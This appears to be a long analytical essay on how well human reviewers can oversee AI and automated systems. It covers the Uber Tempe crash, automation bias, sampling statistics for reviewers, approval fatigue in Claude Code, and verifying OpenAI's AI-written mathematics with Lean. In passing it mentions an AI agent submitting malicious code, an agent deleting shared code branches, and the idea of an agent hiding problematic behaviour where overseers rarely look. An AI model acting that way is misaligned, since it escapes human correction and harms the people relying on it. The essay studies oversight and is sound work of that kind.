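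An external liaison with access to the recordings could have helped by counting how often operators looked down in a random sample of trips. This would not have required sitting in a car or understanding the software. No outside body was doing anything similar. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test or to explain how they would keep operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require both and have a group of experts evaluate each application before issuing a permit.

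### Who took the blame

Maricopa County's prosecutors passed the case to a neighbouring county because they had worked with Uber before. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons in her letter. She sent the case back for a decision on Vasquez and advised the police to commission an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

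Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was only a matter of time.

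*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. In Elish's account, the person who takes the blame had limited control over what went wrong, and blaming them protects the technological system. She doesn't claim that anyone has to plan this. Reporters look for a person to blame, investigators start with whoever was closest, and the managers and designers who shaped the situation are less visible.

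Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one critical tank, and the readings the operators had suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false information, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started it.

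Tempe fits the concept less neatly. Vasquez wasn't misled by her instruments, since the information she needed was on the road ahead, and she was breaking a rule she knew. She had more control than anyone else during the last six seconds, but no say in the decisions that had made those seconds so dangerous, such as removing her colleague or delaying the alert. Prosecutors focused on those six seconds, and the people who had made the earlier decisions never had to answer for them in court.

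The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, thinks this ranks the causes wrongly. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful laps of the same route, and finds it inexplicable that the investigators recognised this and still named the operator as the cause.

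Whether Vasquez's lapse was inevitable is partly an empirical question, and Uber had the means to answer it. If most operators watched the road when they were alone, Vasquez was an exception, but if most let their attention drift, the job was impossible as designed. The 18 known offenders don't settle the question, because supervisors seldom looked for more.

### Vigilance and rare errors

Psychologists have studied this sort of job since the Second World War. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began to investigate in 1943 why British radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes his clock test, in which participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in short, equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally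 jumped twice the usual distance. Their performance declined after 30 minutes. Even highly motivated people found it hard to keep going without mistakes, as *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes, so telling monitors to try harder has limited value.

Fatigue within one session explains only part of Vasquez's behaviour. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes, which seems consistent with fatigue, but her longest look away from the road came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, and she had put her phone in the console before setting off. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and may have learned that nothing much happened if she looked away.

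Errors are also harder to find when they are rare, even if the person is fresh and the evidence stays on the screen. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. When targets fell from 50% of images to 1%, people went from missing 7% of them to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything seem to give up sooner on each image. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists in which more than a third of missed cancers were in areas the radiologist had never looked at directly.

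Practice doesn't eliminate this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers. In breast screening, about three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so the people reading the images spend nearly all their time on ones without cancer.

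So as an AI system improves, its reviewer sees fewer errors and becomes more likely to miss each one. The total number missed can still fall. In 1,000 of Wolfe's images, people would miss about 35 of 500 targets if half the images contained one, and about three of ten if 1% did. An organisation that cares about the number of errors is better off with the improved system, but it can't keep assuming that the reviewer catches 93% of them because that was the rate in an early trial, when errors were common.

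### Following wrong advice

People watching a clock or searching images have no automated aid. Adding one introduces automation bias. The standard demonstration is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention, but it occasionally failed to do so. When it failed, people with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for people who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, people followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges showed the correct reading.

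Skitka and her colleagues call these errors of omission and errors of commission. The Tempe crash was an error of omission, since the car gave no alert until it was too late and Vasquez did nothing. A benefits officer who signs a wrongful refusal because the software recommended it commits an error of commission. The distinction matters because some remedies work on only one kind of error.

Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced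 readers classified 82% and 46% correctly, respectively, so they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

Those experiments had a correct answer to find. Discrimination is harder to spot because each decision may look reasonable by itself. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. An overseer who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing that the system marks down a whole group, and would need to compare decisions across many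 cases.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With no advice or neutral advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. But when the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed that preference in up to 90% of cases.

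Unlike the older aids, recent language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received only sound recommendations. All 44 had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The gap shows that the doctors given faulty recommendations failed to filter out the errors. It doesn't show that they would have done better with no advice, because the comparison group had good advice throughout. Skitka's students could have caught a bad instruction by glancing at a gauge, but these doctors had to reason their way to a different diagnosis.

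In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, humans and AI together performed slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to help when the people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed the people. Someone who is less accurate than the system will often override it in the wrong places. That is a poor argument for abandoning oversight, though, because average performance is little evidence of whether a person would catch a single fatal error.

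### Whether a second person helps

After the Tempe crash, Uber took the obvious step of putting the second operator back when it resumed testing in December 2018. The evidence on pairs of monitors is less encouraging than one might expect.

In 2000 Skitka and Mosier, with Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt, repeated their flight simulation with two-person crews. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* reports that crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events when the aid didn't alert them, and to follow its wrong instructions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find rare targets. In one of them two people searched together, and the pairs found no more of the rare targets.

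Both experiments put the two people in front of the same display at the same time. If the aid misses a problem, neither person gets an alert, and each may assume that the other is watching. Radiology departments often organise double reading differently, with two readers who assess each mammogram separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening with adding extra images that contain known targets to keep a reader alert, and found that the extra images did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Separate readings at least prevent one person's verdict from becoming the other's starting point. But both readers can still give up early on the same difficult image, so multiplying their miss rates will underestimate how often both miss a target.

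*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, gives three reasons why hiring more guards might not make a nuclear site safer. Safeguards can fail together from a common cause. People may take less care if they believe that someone else will catch the mistake. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. The third reason resembles what happened at Uber, where the presence of an operator made it acceptable to suppress emergency braking.

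Uber did lose something by removing the passenger. In the laboratory, both crew members were trying to do the task and were tested on whether they noticed a fault. A second person in Vasquez's car would also have been watching her. An external liaison can provide the same benefit by checking whether the reviewers are doing their job. A second opinion on the decision itself, such as the AI Act's second confirmation of a face-recognition match, is more useful if the second person works from different evidence.

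### Petrov and the maintainer

Some people do reject a machine's warning. In a famous case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead. No missiles arrived, and investigators later attributed the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

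He had reasons that didn't come from the satellites. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. Ground radar showed nothing. He also knew the system was new, and he didn't trust it. In later interviews he admitted that he had been far from certain. His story shows the kinds of reasons a person can have for resisting, but we can't use it to estimate how often people would resist. It is famous because he was right, and an officer with equally good reasons might have been wrong on another night.

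Code review is a more ordinary example. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute described in August 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code from an AI agent.

Petrov and the maintainer each had a particular item that demanded a decision, an alarm or a proposed change, while Vasquez had to stay alert for hours in case something appeared. Cigna's doctors also had particular items to decide, thousands of them, but this didn't help because they had neither the time nor the records to form their own view. Petrov had independent grounds for doubting the alarm, and a maintainer can read the code itself without relying on the contributor's description.

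### Remedies with evidence behind them

A reviewer can get independent grounds by judging the case before seeing the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people deciding how to make a meal healthier. Some had to commit to an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they disliked the designs that worked best.

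Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, in which participants judged whether fictional defendants were guilty. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own opinion. It is easy to arrange for an outside liaison to form an opinion first. The city in the housing example could send the claimant's payslips and the rules, and withhold the system's refusal until the liaison had written down an answer. This takes much longer per case than reading a summary, and it would not work for someone monitoring a moving car.

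Training has a narrower effect. In the crew experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A warning evidently helps people question an automated instruction but does little when they receive none.

Researchers have tried many ways to help people catch rare errors, and most have failed. Of the seven that Wolfe's group tested, only inserting short bursts of common targets with immediate feedback increased detection, and it also led to more false alarms. Forcing people to slow down didn't work, and neither did showing them where they had looked, in the experiment on eye-movement feedback. Incentives look more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. An organisation could apply this by paying reviewers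 more for a confirmed error than for a routine approval, although someone would have to check that the errors were real.

Another approach is to have the system ask for help, so that the human doesn't have to watch constantly. Self-driving companies still use people in this way. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an investigation that began in February 2026, describes remote staff who help cars through difficult situations. This suits human attention much better, but it relies on the system detecting when it needs help. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations, because many cannot detect when a situation is beyond their capabilities. In Tempe, Uber's software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

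Uber's changes after the crash did not rely on the operator alone. It monitored operators' attention in real time, cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. It also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep track of an object's path after reclassifying it. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help.

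## One outside reviewer and 2,000 decisions a day

A reviewer can be rested, independent and well informed and still see too few cases to vouch for a system. Suppose the city from the housing example has an AI system that makes 2,000 benefit decisions a day, and one external liaison reviews them for seven hours a day at five minutes each. The liaison would review 84 decisions, or 4.2% of the day's total.

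We assume for now that the liaison draws the 84 cases at random and spots every error in them. Both assumptions are optimistic, and we will have to drop them later.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the liaison finds no errors on the first day. If 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, that would be 20 bad decisions a day. Each case the liaison drew would have a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 84 were sound would be 0.99⁸⁴, or about 43%. One clean day is therefore weak evidence against a 1% error rate.

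For a firmer statement, call the error rate p and the number of reviews n. The chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, and we want the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the error rate were higher than that, the liaison would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. So if the liaison finds no errors in n random reviews, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it is a good approximation once n is above 30 or so.

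Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths or complications in a whole series of operations. Drug-safety specialists also use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

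If the liaison reviews 84 of the city's decisions in a day and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/84, or 3.6%, which would allow 71 bad decisions a day. Twenty such days make 1,680 reviews and lower the bound to 0.18%, which still allows 3.6 bad decisions a day. If the city wants to announce that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the liaison needs to review 30,000 decisions without finding an error. That takes about 357 working days, and even then the system could be making a bad decision every five days.

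For a large caseload, the bound depends almost entirely on how many cases the liaison reads, and their share of the total, here 4.2%, doesn't appear in the formula. The city learns as much from 84 reviews of a system that makes 200,000 decisions a day as from 84 reviews of one that makes 2,000. Sampling therefore takes little work even for a very large system, but at 200,000 decisions a day the same error rate would harm a hundred times as many people.

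A bound for the whole caseload can also hide bad results for a small group. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, only about 84 of the 1,680 reviews concern them, and the bound for that group is still 3.6%. Similarly, if the city updates the software after 15 of the 20 days, only the last five days of reviews cover the current version, and the bound for that version is 0.71%.

### Errors the liaison reads and misses

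If the liaison notices only 70% of the errors in the cases they read, a review turns up an error with probability 0.7p, so the rule of three limits 0.7p to 3/n, and p to 3/(0.7n). After 20 clean days the bound is about 0.26%, or five bad decisions a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

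The odds are far worse for any single decision. Suppose the system wrongly stops one family's benefit, and they could lose their home. The liaison has a 4.2% chance of drawing that case and then a 70% chance of noticing the error, so the chance of catching it is 0.042 × 0.7, or 2.9%. A city that presents the liaison as a protection for each claimant is promising more than a 4.2% sample can provide.

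The 70% is an assumption, and an organisation has to test its reviewer to find the real figure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi suggest "canaries", known errors planted in the work to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the city plants 50 and the liaison catches 35, the true detection rate probably lies between 56% and 81%. The measured rate can also be too high if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

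The AI company Anthropic ran a test of this kind with Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before running a command. In the test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

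At a detection rate of 5%, the liaison's 1,680 reviews would be equivalent to 84 perfect ones, so a month of work would support no stronger a conclusion than a perfect reviewer's first day. Someone with five minutes per case would probably detect more than that. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the test shows how misleading it is to count approvals as reviews.

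### Objections that turn out to be wrong

The liaison will also object to some sound decisions, perhaps because a document is missing or a rule has an exception they don't know about. Suppose they object to 5% of sound decisions, and one decision in 1,000 is bad. Over 20 days, the 1,680 cases should include about 1.7 bad decisions, of which the liaison catches 1.2. They also object to about 84 sound ones, so about one in 85 of their objections is right.

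In general, if d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of objections that are right is:

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

With d = 0.7, f = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this comes to 1.4%.

This would damage the liaison's credibility. City staff would receive about four objections a day, look into each and find almost all of them mistaken. After a month they would have good reason to expect the next one to be mistaken too, and a correct objection would look much like the others. The liaison might respond by objecting only when certain, which would let more real errors through. An official who wanted to end the contract could truthfully say that nearly 99% of the liaison's objections were wrong, even though the liaison judges 95% of sound decisions correctly and catches most of the errors in the decisions they review.

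With a 5% false-alarm rate, a liaison who reviewed 84 sound cases a day would object to none of them only about once in 75 days. A "clean" day therefore has to mean one with no upheld objections, and somebody has to decide which objections to uphold. If the city decides, it can keep the record clean by rejecting them all. The reassuring figure from the rule of three would then depend on the word of the organisation under review.

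A second, slower look at the doubtful cases greatly reduces false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for a two-stage automated check. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower stage reconsiders only what the filter flagged, which brings false alarms down to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of just 52 real examples. If the city's errors were as rare as one in 1,000, adding the second stage at these rates would raise the share of objections that were correct from about 1% to 17%. The liaison could copy the method by spending another half-hour on each case they were inclined to object to, which would leave time for about 64 cases a day instead of 84.

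### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the city hires another liaison, who also misses 30% of errors, and has both of them read the same cases. If their misses were independent, only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of errors would get past them both. But as with two readers of the same mammogram, an error that is hard for one may be hard for the other. If each misses a share m of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

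m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, both liaisons miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%, of the errors. The new liaison catches only about a third of what the original one missed. If ρ were 1, they would miss exactly the same errors, and the city would have paid for a second review that found nothing new.

In Anthropic's test, a human and an automated check both judged each dangerous command. The humans missed 910 of the 1,053 commands, and the check missed 116. If their misses had been independent, about 9.5% of the commands would have gotten past both. Anthropic's counts imply that 110 did, or 10.4%, so the two were close to independent. But this added little protection because the humans caught so few errors, stopping only six of the 116 commands that the check had allowed.

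The city should also consider having the two people read different cases. They would then cover 168 decisions a day, and the chance of catching the family's wrongful decision would rise from 2.9% to 5.9%. If both read the same cases, it would rise to 3.8% at best. A second reading makes more sense for decisions so serious that someone already reads every one.

### Who picks the cases

All of these bounds rely on random selection. Suppose 40 of the city's 2,000 daily decisions are wrong, and all 40 concern people with irregular incomes. The city chooses the liaison's cases and sends claims from people with a steady salary, since those are quick to check. The liaison finds no errors for 20 days, applies the rule of three and reports an error rate below 0.18%. The true rate is 2%, eleven times that bound. This can happen even if the liaison reads every file correctly and nobody at the city intends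 to deceive.

The system can also distort which cases are reviewed. Many organisations would sensibly have it refer the cases it is least sure about, but then the liaison never sees the errors it makes with confidence. More worryingly, Mitchell and her colleagues suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could keep its problematic behaviour there.

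A liaison who draws the sample should do it after the system has made its decisions, so that neither the city nor the software can treat the sampled cases differently. They also need a complete list of decisions, since they can't select one that is missing. They can check for gaps by comparing the city's list with a count that someone else holds, such as the number of decision letters a printing firm posted that day.

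### Reviewing before the act

Reviewing a random sample of decisions afterwards can measure how well a system performs, and it can help people in the sample if the city can reverse the decisions about them. But it comes too late for acts that nobody can undo. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of agents going too far, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In the housing case, the city can pay arrears to a family whose benefit it wrongly stopped, but it may not be able to get their home back.

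The liaison has to approve such acts before they take effect, which is feasible only if there are few of them. They may be rare among the actions of AI agents in general. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and finds that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category that included sending an email to a customer. If the same share held in the city, there would be 16 irreversible acts a day. The liaison could review all of them in 80 minutes and still have time for 68 random cases.

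With risk-based selection, the liaison reads the cases that seem most likely to be wrong, such as those with unusual incomes or conflicting documents. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is bad, and half of the bad decisions fall in the riskiest tenth of the caseload. The table compares three ways of allocating the 84 daily reviews, assuming a 70% detection rate.

| Use of the 84 reviews | Bad decisions found in 20 days | Bound after 20 days with no confirmed error | Chance of stopping a particular bad irreversible act |
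|---|---|---|---|
| 84 at random, afterwards | 1.2 | 0.26% | None (2.9% chance of finding it too late) |
| 84 from the riskiest tenth, afterwards | 5.9 | None for the other nine tenths | None |
| 16 irreversible acts in advance, 68 at random afterwards | 1.2 | 0.32% for the reversible decisions | 70% |

Risk-based selection finds five times as many errors as random sampling, so more of the liaison's objections are right. But it depends on a good guess about where the errors are, and if the guess is wrong, nobody will find out unless the liaison also reviews some random cases from the rest of the caseload. Prior approval raises the bound on the other decisions only slightly here, from 0.26% to 0.32%. A city that cares most about irreversible harm should choose prior approval, and could still direct some of the remaining 68 reviews to risky cases.

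The 0.8% figure may not apply to a benefits office, though. Nearly half the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, and the company used its own model to judge which actions were irreversible. If more than 4.2% of the city's decisions were irreversible, approving them would take up the liaison's whole day and leave a backlog. Someone must also decide in advance which types of act need approval, and any act wrongly left off that list goes through without it. Claude Code's automated check skips file reads and searches, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse. It covers most other actions, including shell commands and changes to outside systems.

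### When the approvals pile up

Prior approval is useful at 16 requests a day partly because the reviewer spends five minutes on each. Users of Claude Code may face dozens or hundreds of requests, and Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of them. Most of these requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of those plans. Some of those users may simply have wanted something different, but people seem more willing to push back on one substantial proposal than on a stream of small ones.

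Many users eventually stop approving each action. Anthropic's February study found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users had moved from a gate to a switch. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but people often interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users caught.

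Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the planted commands because users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

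Organisations face the same pressure when AI increases the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each had doubled.

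As the load grew, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. This pattern suggests that each person had a fairly fixed amount of attention for review, and that the company handled the additional pull requests with quick approvals and software, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

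Engineers reversed about the same share of software changes as before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Engineers have to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, so a flat rate could mean that faults stayed equally rare, or that they became more common and people caught a smaller share. A clean record from the liaison is ambiguous for the same reason when nobody knows what share of faults the liaison catches.

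In open-source projects, human review of AI agents' work appears even more limited. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and judging from the paper's counts, people took part in recorded reviews of only about 16%. Maintainers may have looked at others without leaving a comment. Reviewers who do engage seem to do more work on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code.

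## Checking OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an AI model that it has not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had set the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release left mathematicians with a backlog to review, and a human referee can spend months on a single difficult paper.

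Mathematicians do have an advantage over the reviewers in a benefits office, because a weak checker can sometimes confirm a proof that it could never have found. For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied a version that a computer can check.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author states a theorem in terms of exact definitions and writes a proof in which every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier theorems. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a mathematician who distrusts OpenAI can download the files and verify the proof on another computer rather than rely on someone's attestation.

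The check covers only the statement as written in Lean. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If an author accidentally writes a formal statement that requires only one of the two numbers to be prime, Lean will accept a very short proof, because every such number is 2 plus another positive whole number. That proof is valid, but it leaves Goldbach's conjecture open. So a person has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they match the paper. They should also look for added axioms and for "sorry", which marks a gap in a Lean proof, although the software can find both.

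Reading the formal statement can be far less work than reading the proof. One manuscript takes 199 pages to narrow down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines. The statement uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for rigging. Somebody outside OpenAI has also repeated the computer check.

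A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the proof in the paper is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a bad proof of it. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound. In the terms of the housing case, Lean had confirmed that the decision was right but not that the stated reasons were the operative ones.

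Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI had announced in September. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, which makes it weaker. For another estimate, the Lean files contain a different bound and argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatches probably don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate can't rely on the Lean check.

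Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare nine lines of Lean with one theorem. But it is a reason not to leave that comparison to another program.

### What OpenAI released and what others have found

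About 42% of the 372 principal results came with a complete Lean proof. In August, OpenAI had released ten results with a Lean proof for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post. In October, OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, a Romanian news report, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean proof might have problems.

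On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing the proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says outside experts detected the error.

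More errors could spread in the same way, because many of the manuscripts build on one another. One, if correct, would settle the famous question of whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the release, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. They also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the release matched the original problems.

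Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some proofs. He worries most about the proofs that nobody has formalised, some of which may be very hard to check any other way. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

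Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These would help people decide how far to trust the results that nobody has checked. They make no difference to a result with a valid Lean proof, which is true however many other problems the model failed to solve. Evidence from sampling is weaker in this respect, because a company can spoil it by choosing the cases.

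OpenAI consulted an outside advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group stated that its involvement did not validate the results, Mediafax reports, so OpenAI could not fairly claim its endorsement. Later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times, and until then nobody else can check it, whether with Lean or by other means.

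### Questions a bluffing prover can't answer

Lean needs the whole proof in writing, and for some claims a written proof would be far too long. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker could test a claim by asking questions instead of reading a full proof. In their set-up, a "prover" with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a checker with very little, who doesn't trust the prover, has to decide whether to believe it.

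Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if you can turn one into the other by relabelling its dots. A prover can easily show that two graphs are the same by handing over the relabelling. Showing that they differ is harder. With 20 dots there are about 2.4 quintillion relabellings to rule out, and nobody knows a short written proof that works for every pair. But the prover can convince the checker like this:

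1. The checker tosses a coin in secret to choose graph A or graph B.
2. The checker shuffles the labels on the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The checker compares the answer with the coin.

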